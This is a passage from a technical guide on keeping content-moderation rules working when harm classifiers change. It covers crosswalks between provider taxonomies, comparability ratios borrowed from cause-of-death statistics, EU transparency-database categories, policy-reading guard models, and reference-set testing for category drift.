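An integrator has less to rewrite if its rules never mention the provider's categories. It can define its own list, an internal taxonomy, and keep a crosswalk from each provider's categories to that list. The most useful internal categories describe situations that the integrator wants to handle differently. The homework service might start with three:

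| Internal category | Action | OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at risk of self-harm | Crisis message | `self-harm`, `self-harm/intent`, `self-harm/instructions` | S11, in part |
| Threat against someone | Human review | `violence`, `harassment/threatening` | S1, S2 |
| Sexual content | Block | `sexual`, `sexual/minors` | S3, S4, S12 |

If OpenAI renames `violence`, the engineers edit only one cell. A service that has used five providers or versions also needs only five crosswalks, one from each to its own list, instead of the 20 needed to convert each one directly to every other.

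However, a stable name can hide a change, because the dashboard keeps the same label even if the new category covers only half as much. The crosswalk should therefore state how well each pair of categories matches. Each record should also include the provider's original category and the crosswalk's version, so that engineers can recalculate the internal categories if they find a mistake in the crosswalk.

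### How closely two categories match

People who link library catalogues have the same problem, and *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009), from the web standards body W3C, defines a standard vocabulary for it. An exact match means a high degree of confidence that two concepts are interchangeable across a wide range of searches. A close match means they are interchangeable in only some searches. A broad match links a concept to a wider one, and a narrow match links it to a narrower one.

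| Match from old to new | A rule moved to the new category | Can old records become new ones? | Can new records become old ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Acts on the same content | Yes | Yes |
| Close | Differs on some items | Approximately | Approximately |
| Broad | Acts on extra content | Yes | No |
| Narrow | Misses some content | No | Yes |

Amazon's "Drugs & Tobacco" category is a broad match for its old "Drugs" category, and Mistral's split of dangerous and criminal content produced two narrow matches. After a split, an integrator can combine the new categories to recreate the old one, but it can't divide its old records between the new categories without running the content through a classifier again.

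Many harm categories overlap without either containing the other. SKOS has no separate link type for this, so an integrator may want to add a "partial overlap" type and assume that mappings of that type lose information in both directions.

If category A matches B exactly and B matches C exactly, then A matches C. This doesn't hold for close matches. If each of three successive matches keeps 95% of the content, only about 86% may be left after the third. Mapping each new version directly to the internal taxonomy is therefore safer than mapping it to the previous version.

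These definitions suit searches, where a few irrelevant results do little harm. An integrator should run labelled items through both classifiers before treating two harm categories as an exact match.

### What a Perspective crosswalk loses

Perspective's users need to map its categories to a replacement's by the end of December. Sieve's *Migrate from Google Perspective API* maps them to the company's own moderation service. The guide is an example of a mapping, but it isn't evidence that Sieve's service works as well as Perspective, because it gives no test results and Sieve has an interest in making the move look easy.

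| Perspective score | Sieve category | Old rule that no longer works as written |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | `toxicity` | Hide hostile comments but publish friendly ones that contain swearing |
| Profanity | `toxicity` | Mask swear words and leave other rude comments alone |
| Severe toxicity | `toxicity`, with a higher threshold | Score severe abuse separately from ordinary rudeness |
| Insult | `harassment` | Act on insults but not on other bullying |
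| Identity attack | `hate_speech` | Count only attacks based on race, religion or another identity |
| Threat | `violence` | Alert security staff only to threats of physical harm |
| Sexually explicit | `sexual` | Block explicit comments whatever their flirtation score |
| Flirtation | `sexual`, with reduced scores | Discourage flirting without acting on other sexual content |

The mappings for toxicity and sexually explicit content, which Sieve describes as direct, aren't exact because Sieve's `toxicity` category also includes profanity and its `sexual` category includes flirtation. In all eight matches, Sieve's category is broader than the old one, so a newspaper could convert its old labels to Sieve's categories but couldn't convert Sieve's results back.

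A broad match can cause problems even when it adds protection, as the mapping for threats shows. Sieve's `violence` includes threats of doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home). A newspaper would probably want to know about both, but if its old rule triggered a call to a security guard for every threat, the guard would now get calls about leaked addresses too.

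Sieve also offers an endpoint that accepts requests and returns scores in Perspective's format, so an integrator has to change only the web address and the key. This makes the lost distinctions hard to notice, because the code still requests `PROFANITY` and receives a number. If that number comes from the general toxicity score, a rule for comments with high profanity and low toxicity may never apply.

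A newspaper could rebuild its rule for swearing with a word list, which Sieve supports. Sieve's own format also has sub-scores, which might restore some of the other distinctions.

Another vendor, Vettly, maps the same scores differently. Its *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* keeps profanity separate but maps toxicity to harassment. Sieve recommends a higher threshold for severe toxicity, while Vettly recommends a lower one, between 0.3 and 0.5. A newspaper that automatically deleted severely toxic comments could therefore start deleting fairly mild ones if it followed Vettly's advice. Vettly also says that its "OpenAI provider" covers profanity at no cost. This may refer to OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, but none of that endpoint's thirteen categories is for profanity.

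Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists separate categories for profanity and insults, so a newspaper could keep those two rules. But its "Violent" category covers descriptions of violence and gore, so a rule for threats would also catch a reader's account of a battle. The newspaper's choice of a replacement therefore depends partly on which rules it can do without.

### Similar names, different coverage

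A shared standard should make it easier to map one set of categories to another. MLCommons publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark with twelve types of hazard, and some developers now map their classifiers to it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) groups the twelve hazards into seven categories for a small classifier that runs on ordinary processors. The paper merges hazards that had too little training data or that a classifier would detect in similar ways.

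They call the conversion back to AILuminate's hazards "lossy but consistent". Their sexual content category combines sex crimes, child sexual exploitation and adult sexual content. Converting it back assigns all three hazards to each record, so an erotic story about adults would also count towards child exploitation. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but it would be a serious error in a report to the police. Two other categories are wider than the standard's. Privacy, for example, also covers leaks of confidential company information.

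da Cruz Filho and colleagues concluded that they couldn't compare their classifier directly with several others on these categories, because the taxonomies differed too much. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, got round this by reducing the output of 35 classifiers to "safe" or "unsafe". This allows a comparison of overall detection, but the homework service couldn't use the result to find out which classifier is best at detecting self-harm.

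Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, created their own list of eleven categories to test 33 moderation systems. They found existing taxonomies too detailed, incomplete or uneven. Some had several categories for cyber attacks but grouped assault, drug offences and harassment together. When they took test items from other datasets, they mapped the labels to their own list and then checked by hand that each item fitted. An integrator could also check a sample from each category by hand before relying on a mapping between old and new categories.

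Categories can also differ in whose behaviour they describe. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 category definitions from 17 taxonomies, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google.

| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's situation, or the effect on the user | 15 |
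| Too vague to tell | 30 |

These counts depend on how Egal and Taskin interpreted the definitions. They put twelve of OpenAI's thirteen categories under model output, although OpenAI's definitions refer to "content", which could equally mean a student's message. Their comparison of individual definitions is more useful for mapping categories. Child abuse, for instance, appears under violent crimes in Llama Guard and under sexual content in Microsoft's Azure service. An integrator that matched categories by name would move some child abuse content from one rule to another.

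None of the 17 taxonomies has a category for a child who reveals that somebody else is hurting them. Egal and Taskin give the example of a girl who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. If the homework service added "abuse by someone else" to its internal taxonomy, the cells for every provider would be empty, which would at least show that the service needs another way to find these messages.

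Filling the gap would be difficult. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Blocking a real disclosure would make matters worse, and if the service notified a parent, that parent might be the person responsible.

### Counting the same cases under both systems

Even a good crosswalk leaves a break in the figures. Health statisticians have long dealt with this because governments record causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which changes about every ten years. The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the tenth revision, for deaths from 1999 onwards. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000, and changed some of the rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

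To measure the break, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, compared the codes for 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 under both revisions. They grouped the codes into a list of 113 causes, with the ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes beside each, much like an internal taxonomy with two crosswalks. For each cause, they then calculated a comparability ratio:

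comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision ÷ deaths under the old revision

The same set of deaths included 17,791 from septicemia, or blood poisoning, when classified under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, an increase of almost 20% (a ratio of 1.1949).

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982, because ICD-10 more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another illness. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so the drop was really about 0.7%.

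The homework service can use the same method when it changes classifiers. Suppose it runs 20,000 saved messages through the old and new classifiers and counts those that fall into its internal category for threats.

| | New classifier flags it | New classifier doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier flags it | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| Old classifier doesn't | 30 | 19,570 | 19,600 |
| Total | 300 | 19,700 | 20,000 |

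The comparability ratio is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. Suppose the old classifier flagged 520 threats in March and the new one flagged 410 in April. The comparable March figure is 520 × 0.75, or 390, so threats rose by about 5%, even though the raw counts show a 21% fall. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.81. The true change could be anywhere from a 2% fall to a 13% rise, so the service shouldn't announce an increase.

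The ratio corrects only totals. Staff can use it to estimate that the new classifier would have flagged about 351 of March's 520 messages, plus about 39 that the old one let through, but they can't use it to identify those messages. If a parent disputes one decision from March, staff need the original response or the saved message. The ratio also doesn't help with choosing a new threshold.

A ratio can be close to 1 even when records have changed category. Cancer had a ratio of 1.0068, although many deaths moved into the category and others moved out.

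Ratios also go out of date. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536, mainly because deaths classified as presenile dementia under ICD-9 counted as Alzheimer's under ICD-10. Those deaths increased quickly over the next two years, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for 1998 would be at least 1.69.

The same thing could happen to the homework service. Suppose the new classifier is better at ignoring violence in history essays. Of the 400 messages the old classifier flagged, 240 were essays and 160 were conversations. The new classifier flags 120 essays and 180 conversations, so the ratios are 0.5 and 1.125. If March's 520 messages included only 130 essays, the comparable total is 65 + 439, or about 504, instead of 390. Threats would then have fallen by almost 19% rather than risen by 5%. The service should calculate separate ratios for groups that behave differently, if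 it has enough messages in each.

A small change in the coding rules can also change the ratio considerably. Anderson and colleagues first calculated a ratio of 0.8527 for motor vehicle accidents. It became 0.9754 after US officials decided to keep counting accidents on a road as motor vehicle accidents when the certificate didn't mention a motor. A ratio is therefore valid only for the versions of both classifiers, their thresholds and the crosswalk used to calculate it, and the service should store all of these with it.

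### The EU's new categories in 2025

Online platforms in the EU had to remap their own records in 2025. Under the Digital Services Act, they file statements of reasons in the EU's public Transparency Database and publish regular reports with totals. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) explains that inconsistent reports had made platforms hard to compare. The Commission introduced a common template for the reports and changed the database to match it on 1 July 2025.

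Before the change, the database had 14 categories, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026). It now has 16.

| Old category | New category |
|---|---|
| Unsafe and/or illegal products | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
| Scope of platform service | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
| Non-consensual behaviour | No successor listed |
| Pornography or sexualized content | No successor listed |
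| None | Consumer information infringements |
| None | Cyber violence |
| None | Cyber violence against women |
| None | Type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier |

The other ten categories kept their names. A chart of pornography removals would fall to zero in July 2025, even if platforms removed as much pornography as before.

A platform that sent an old category name under the new rules would get an error, which would alert it to the mistake. The database accepts up to 100 statements in one request and rejects all of them if any contains an invalid value.

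Some optional keywords kept their names but changed in meaning. `KEYWORD_HATE_SPEECH` used to mean simply "Hate speech", but the European Commission now describes it as illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics. A platform that used the keyword for legal slurs that broke its own rules could keep sending it without an error, even though the new description doesn't cover them.

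The Commission left older statements in the old schema and published a table matching the old names to the new ones. The table has no counts, so it can't provide comparability ratios. A platform could calculate its own ratios by categorizing a sample of decisions from June 2025 under both schemas. Outside researchers can't easily do this because, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out, the database excludes the moderated content for privacy reasons, and the category is the main clue to which rule the platform enforced.

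Platforms also need fuller records than the database requires. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked the new schema against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve and found full answers to four.

The European Commission says that people can now check the database against the reports because the two use matching categories. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this check for eight large platforms, using data from the second half of 2025. It compares the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions. This number should be about the same in the database and the reports.

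| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms followed different procedures for the reports and the database. Facebook and Instagram also added their own infringement categories to the reports instead of using the free-text field. A crosswalk could handle the extra categories, but it couldn't explain why YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database.

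## Classifiers that read the harm policy as an input

Integrators need crosswalks because moderation providers define the harm categories. Some newer safety classifiers let integrators define the categories themselves in a written policy sent with each request. The classifier evaluates content against that policy, so integrators can change a definition by editing the text.

### Fixed outputs and written definitions

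A classifier with fixed categories has one output for each. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a recent example from the AI company Reflection. The model turns a conversation into a list of numbers, *h*, and calculates a score for each of 14 harm categories:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each category has its own *w* and *b*, which the model learned from labelled examples. The model is never given a written definition of the category. To add a fifteenth category, Reflection would need new examples and more training.

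Google's ShieldGemma reads a definition instead. Based on the description in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), it works like this:

1. The integrator's software combines the content and the definition of a harm into one text, and asks whether the content breaks the policy.
2. The model calculates how likely "Yes" and "No" are as the next word.
3. The software divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75.
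4. The software treats the content as a violation if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

A new definition changes the text in step 1 and leaves the model as it was.

Some of these models check one harm per call. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used Shieldstral, a small Mistral model, to apply the social network Bluesky's policy. Each post required ten calls, one per harm label, and every call included the full policy.

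Other models check every category in one call. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, describe a model from Alibaba with 28 built-in harm categories. Its instructions list only their names and short codes, because the model learned the definitions in training. An integrator can add a category below the list. For dangerous online challenges, the homework service might write:

```
- a: Dangerous Online Challenges
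  - Text that dares, encourages or instructs someone to copy a stunt
    that could seriously injure them.
  - Text in which someone says they are doing such a stunt or plan to.
  - News reports, safety lessons and questions about the risks of a
    stunt do not belong in this category.
```

The code has to be a single letter because the model gives its verdict as one token, the unit of text it produces at each step. The probability of that token is the score.

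Adding this text can also change an existing category. YuFeng-XGuard's built-in "Physical Health" category already covers dangerous challenges, along with self-harm and eating disorders, and the model returns only the most relevant category. Some messages that were labeled `ph` may now be labeled `a`. The integrator has then split a category, which creates the same risk to old rules as a split made by the provider.

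### Training a model to follow a changed policy

A model given a new policy may not follow it. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model from Ant Group, explains that classifiers often learn to associate certain content with a fixed label. The paper's remedy is to train on the same content under different policies, with a new label each time.

Lin and colleagues generate such examples with a larger language model. It writes rules that add, widen or narrow a category, and some of these rules reverse the original label. The larger model then relabels the content using only the new rules, and another model checks the result. Bai and colleagues also vary how they present the policy, showing all of it, part of it or a reworded version, so that their model can't rely on familiar titles or a fixed order.

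Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, train an image classifier on matched pairs. Each pair has one image and two policies, one that blocks the image and one that permits it. Part of the training penalty is:

max(0, *m* − [*s*(blocking policy) − *s*(permitting policy)])

Here *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" and *m* is the minimum gap the researchers want between the two scores. If *m* is 1, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 bring no penalty, while scores of 2.0 and 1.8 bring a penalty of 0.8. A model that scored guns the same under every policy would get the full penalty of 1.

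The games company Roblox relied more on varied training data. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on 384,233 examples from three public datasets and their own synthetic data. They kept each dataset's original categories instead of converting them to a common list, so the model had to work with several taxonomies.

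### Results on new and changed categories

Roblox's headline result looks like strong evidence that a model can apply unfamiliar categories. On the company's own benchmark of 2,872 examples, Roblox Guard had an F1 score of 79.6%, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are violations.

But the model had already been trained on these categories. Nandwana and colleagues had produced its synthetic training data by giving a language model a policy document with all of Roblox's categories and definitions. When they left that data out of training, the model's F1 on the benchmark fell to 20.3%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, a general model. The result mostly shows that it helps to train on a policy before enforcing it, which an integrator with a new category hasn't done.

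Roblox Guard did better on public datasets it had not trained on, scoring 79.1% on ToxicChat and 85.7% on HarmBench. These datasets are fairer tests of how it handles a new taxonomy, although many of the harms in them are familiar.

Lin and colleagues tested added and changed categories on separate benchmarks. One adds rules for an online shop, and the other widens or narrows existing categories.

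| Model | New category: recall, precision, F1 | Changed category: recall, precision, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84, 0.99, 0.91 | 0.89, 0.65, 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64, 0.99, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.52, 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.91, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.64, 0.77 |

All three models did better at applying a new category than at moving the boundary of an old one. With a changed boundary, about a third of the items YuFeng-XGuard flagged were false alarms. Qwen3-32B, a general model with no special training for moderation, had the best F1 on both benchmarks, though it is larger and has to write out its reasoning first.

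Bai and colleagues provide the most useful test for the homework service. They divided 2,000 examples equally among four situations and measured how often each model gave the right verdict under the policy it received.

| Verdict under the usual policy | Correct verdict under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
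| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

The last row applies to an integrator who bans something the model has learned to classify as harmless. SingGuard did better than the general model there but still missed 43% of violations. A classifier may fail to distinguish a dare to hold a dangerous pose for a photograph from ordinary teenage fun. The service should therefore expect its new category to be hardest to enforce on content the model would otherwise allow, which is also where the category adds the most protection.

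Song and colleagues found a similar weakness with images. Their larger model's F1 fell from 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 67.0 on policies it hadn't seen. Google's general model Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2 on the unseen policies, but took about six seconds per image instead of 0.16.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard compares

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in 2025. Integrators can run both models themselves, and both reason about a written policy before giving a verdict. Two groups besides Lin and colleagues compared gpt-oss-safeguard with other classifiers.

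Waibl and colleagues come closest to an independent comparison, because their paper presents a benchmark rather than a rival model. They measured how many harmful AI assistant answers each system detected, using 100 examples per category. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94.2% of privacy violations and 80.7% of sexual content, while OpenAI's ordinary moderation model caught 46.2% and 68.0%. The two were almost level on self-harm, at 86.5% and 87.4%. In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard, whose harm categories are fixed, detected more than gpt-oss-safeguard in ten of the eleven categories. These figures don't count false alarms, and they cover standard categories, so they don't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard would handle a new one.

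Ovalle and colleagues gave both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard the policy that their own classifier had learned in training. The OpenAI models trailed the classifier by more than 10 F1 points and needed at least twice the computation. Ovalle and colleagues wrote the policy and built the benchmark, so the comparison favours their model. Even so, a model trained on thousands of examples of one policy will plausibly apply it better than a model that has just read it. For settled categories such as sexual content, a fixed classifier may well remain the better choice.

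### What the integrator takes on

When an integrator uses a policy-reading classifier, a provider can no longer redefine `hate` without the integrator's knowledge, at least while the integrator keeps the same model. The integrator also doesn't have to wait for a provider to recognise a new harm, but it takes on work that the provider used to do.

The policy's wording is the most obvious thing to test. Lin and colleagues give the example of a shop that bans a long list of goods, including "wildlife and hunting tools". When a user asked for three selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels, the model flagged the request with a score of 0.67. The shop may or may not have wanted such requests flagged, but it would have to test the definition to find out that they are. Lin and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both acknowledge that their models may judge inconsistently when rules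 are ambiguous or contradict each other.

A small change of wording can have the same effect as a change of threshold. Suppose that in one week, 50 of the homework service's messages encourage or plan a dangerous challenge, and another 1,000 mention one harmlessly. With the earlier costs of £2 for holding a message and £500 for missing a serious case, two definitions might compare like this:

| Definition | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages held | Cost of holding | Cost of misses | Total |
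|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Discusses a dangerous challenge" | 48 | 300 | £696 | £1,000 | £1,696 |
| "Encourages or plans a dangerous challenge" | 44 | 50 | £188 | £3,000 | £3,188 |

The second definition is more precise, but the first is the better choice with these invented figures. The service would have to run both definitions to find that out.

Adjusting the threshold may not be a good substitute for rewording. Ovalle and colleagues found that models which reason before answering tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. On users' requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5%, close to their classifier's 88.8%. But when they allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.6% for their classifier.

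Reasoning also slows SingGuard, which takes 7.28 seconds per item when it checks each rule in writing and 0.43 seconds when it answers directly. If the homework service handled 20,000 messages a day one at a time, it would need about 40 hours of processing with written reasoning and 2.4 hours without. SingGuard's mixed mode reasons only when the model's first answer is uncertain. It averages 0.67 seconds per item and loses little accuracy, so it seems the sensible setting for live messages. Choosing a smaller model for speed can be a mistake, since Lin and colleagues did not train the small version of YuFeng-XGuard to follow added policies.

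The policy may also fail to reach the model. Oblakov and colleagues warn that the software supplied with their small classifier, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, inserts its own policy and silently discards any system message from the integrator. An integrator who put a new definition in the system message would get normal-looking verdicts based on the built-in policy. Another guard model in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* also applies its built-in policy unless the caller passes replacement definitions through a particular setting.

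HiveTraceGuard-Pro's input starts with the policy and ends with the instruction about what to judge, so software that shortens a long input from either end removes essential text. Oblakov and colleagues advise shortening the conversation in the middle instead.

### Does a new policy need a new model?

Lin and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both present their models as a way to change policies without retraining. Oblakov and colleagues are more cautious, saying that integrators can modify HiveTraceGuard-Pro's policy but that the result "requires fresh validation and may require re-tuning".

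Part of the difference comes from the models. Oblakov and colleagues trained theirs on one policy, so it never learned to follow another. The warning about retuning therefore applies less strongly to YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard, but the warning about validation applies just as much. The results of their own tests include a precision of 0.65 on changed categories and a recall of 57% on newly banned content, and an integrator can't tell from a category's definition whether the model will do better or worse on it. These models let an integrator try a new policy without retraining, but each integrator has to measure whether the policy works well enough to use.

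### Keeping versions of the policy

Hartmann and colleagues object more broadly that a written policy, while letting users supply their own definition, moves the choice to whoever writes the prompt. They add that people version prompts "no more carefully than models were". If an engineer at the homework service edits a sentence of the policy to clear the review queue, the service will record fewer dangerous challenges from that day, with nothing to explain the drop. The integrator will have caused itself the same kind of silent change that Perspective's users suffered.

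Integrators can change the habit this objection describes more easily than Perspective's users could change Jigsaw's. Integrators own their policies, which are short texts. They can keep a policy in the same version control system as their code, require a second person to approve each edit, and restore an old version in minutes.

Each decision should include the policy's version number and a fingerprint of the complete text that reached the model. A fingerprint of the policy file alone wouldn't show whether a template dropped the policy or a length limit cut it off. The software should calculate the fingerprint before inserting the student's message, so that it stays the same from one message to the next. Correcting even a comma will change the fingerprint, which is reasonable because the correction may also change some verdicts.

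A test result applies only to the policy and model that were tested. If the service replaces the model, it has to validate the policy again, even if the wording hasn't changed. Hartmann and colleagues also ask researchers who use language models as judges of toxicity to disclose their prompts and settings. An integrator could disclose the same details to its auditors.

### Adding dangerous challenges to the homework service

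The homework service can start most safely by leaving OpenAI's endpoint in place and running the full-size YuFeng-XGuard alongside it. The existing crisis rule for self-harm then keeps working no matter how the new category behaves.

Before testing anything, the service has to write the definition and choose an action, such as showing a safety notice and sending the message to a reviewer. It also has to decide how to handle neighbouring categories. Since the model may return `ph` for some challenges, the service could send both `a` and `ph` to the reviewer, but this would lengthen the queue. Rewriting `ph` to exclude challenges would be tidier, but the model is weaker at narrowing an existing category.

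The service can then run these tests on a set of labelled messages:

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Messages that encourage, describe or plan a challenge | Missed cases, especially ones that sound like harmless fun |
| News reports, safety lessons and worried questions | False alarms |
| The same messages without the new definition | A model that ignores the definition and relies on its training |
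| A temporary rule against any mention of penguins | A policy that never reaches the model |
| Two or three rewordings of the definition | Verdicts that depend on the choice of words |
| Old messages about self-harm and eating disorders | Content that moves from `ph` to `a` |

Trying the penguin rule takes a minute and would have revealed that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's system message was being discarded. The test shows only that the policy text reaches the model, which may still misjudge a dare.

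If the results are good enough, the service can run the new category for a week without acting on it, while reviewers read a sample of what it flags and what it lets through. It should fix the acceptable number of misses and false alarms beforehand, because it is tempting to accept whatever the test produces. The record for the new category might look like this:

```
policy:       dangerous-challenges 1.0
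fingerprint:  (of the full text sent, without the student's message)
model:        YuFeng-XGuard 8B, with the exact release
mode:         verdict first, explanation only for reviewers
threshold:    0.50 for a
action:       safety notice and human review for a and ph
test results: misses and false alarms, for each wording tried
approved by:  name and date
```

The records should always store the letter `a` with the policy version. Otherwise, if the service later retires this category and reuses its letter for another harm, old decisions would be as ambiguous as Llama Guard's S10.

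## Testing and monitoring for category changes

Version records help an integrator explain a change after it happens. The integrator also has to keep testing the classifier, even when the provider has announced no changes, to catch any change before students lose protection.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly a single test can go out of date. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only by name and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the interface Facchini used. The fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different bias. Providers' stated notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had given less notice than it promised. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model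 changes, rather than at fixed intervals. Integrators don't always know when a model has changed, so they need scheduled audits as well.

| Layer | When to use it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Format test | Every day | New, missing, renamed or moved categories |
| Reference set | Every day or week, and after any announcement | Redefined categories, reused codes and shifted scores |
| Trial on live traffic | Before changing versions | Problems with content that the reference set lacks |
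| Gradual release | During the change | Faults in the new rules |
| Rollback | When another layer reveals a serious fault | Nothing, but it limits the harm |

### Format tests

A format test compares the categories in a response with a saved list:

```
expected = saved_category_names
returned = names in the raw response

new     = returned - expected
missing = expected - returned
if new or missing:
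    alert(new, missing, model_version)
```

The test has to read the raw response, because a client library may discard new category names. With OpenAI, one harmless message is enough, since every response lists all thirteen categories. Rekognition returns only the labels it detects, so the test needs at least one image for every label that has a rule. In AWS's *Use DetectModerationLabels*, a photograph of a gun returns only "Violence" and "Weapon Violence", so testing with that photograph alone would not reveal that AWS had renamed "Explicit Nudity".

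The same sample gives the model version as 3.0, so engineers should build the expected list from real responses rather than from documentation. They should also save each label's parent, or the test will miss it when a label moves to a different parent, as explosions did.

Many teams test their code against a test double, a stand-in that returns saved responses. This is fast and free, but the double will keep returning the old categories after the provider has changed them. *Contract Test* recommends a separate test that checks whether the real service still returns the same results as the double. It suggests scheduling this test according to how often the service changes, often once a day, and says a failure needn't stop a release as an ordinary test failure would. For harm categories, a failure should alert an engineer instead of blocking the release, because that release might contain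 the fix.

### What to put in a reference set

A reference set needs clear violations, harmless items that resemble them, and borderline items, which are the most sensitive to small changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a language model's two most likely answers had almost the same probability. They sent random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and kept those that produced more than one answer. Later, they sent these prompts again and compared the answers. This detected changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that used only the model's output. For a moderation rule with a threshold of 0.80, the nearest equivalent to these prompts is a message that scores 0.79 or 0.81.

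Testing only borderline items would give a poor picture of safety, though. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 classify comments as toxic or harmless. Across updates, 10.9% of results went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of those cases, the model gave the same answer every time they repeated the question, so the item was not borderline. In a set of GitHub discussions, toxic ones made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the new mistakes. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to include plenty of clear violations.

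Ma and colleagues also recommend setting a limit for each group of similar items rather than treating every changed item as a failed test, since an update nearly always changes some. The homework service could investigate any changed result, but delay an upgrade only if recall for a group such as eating disorders fell by more than five percentage points.

The test items should come from the service's own traffic, with names removed, because general text may barely test some categories. When Dai and colleagues sent Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content, so a similar test set would hardly test a crisis rule.

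OpenAI's endpoint is free, but other classifiers can be expensive to test. Dai and colleagues paid about $55 for each run of their 3,121 pages through GPT-4.1, and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) cut paid requests by up to 90% by drawing more items from groups with uncertain results. The best number of items to draw from a group is proportional to *p* × σ, where *p* is the group's share of the full set and σ is its uncertainty. To calculate σ, subtract the sum of the squared probabilities of each result from one, then take the square root.

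Suppose half of a set is clear threats, which the classifier flags 98% of the time, and half is ambiguous ones, which it flags 50% of the time. The uncertainties are about 0.20 and 0.71. With 200 requests, the service should use about 44 on clear threats and 156 on ambiguous ones. These probabilities aren't known at the start, so the program estimates them as results arrive and adjusts the split.

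### How many items are enough

If a new version changes the result for a share *f* of a category's items, the probability that at least one of *n* reference items changes is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of items change and the set has 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of items that change | Reference items needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

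The formula holds only if the reference items are a random sample of the category and their classifications change independently. The classifications of ten near-copies of one threat will probably change together, so the ten add little more than a single item would. If every change concerns eating disorders and the set contains no messages about them, the chance of detecting a change is zero, however large the set is.

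The formula also assumes that results stay the same unless the model changes. If 0.5% of results varied at random between runs, a set of 60 items would show at least one change in 26% of runs, or a false alarm about every four days with daily runs. Repeating the changed items helps. Dai and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and also repeated an unrelated page as a control.

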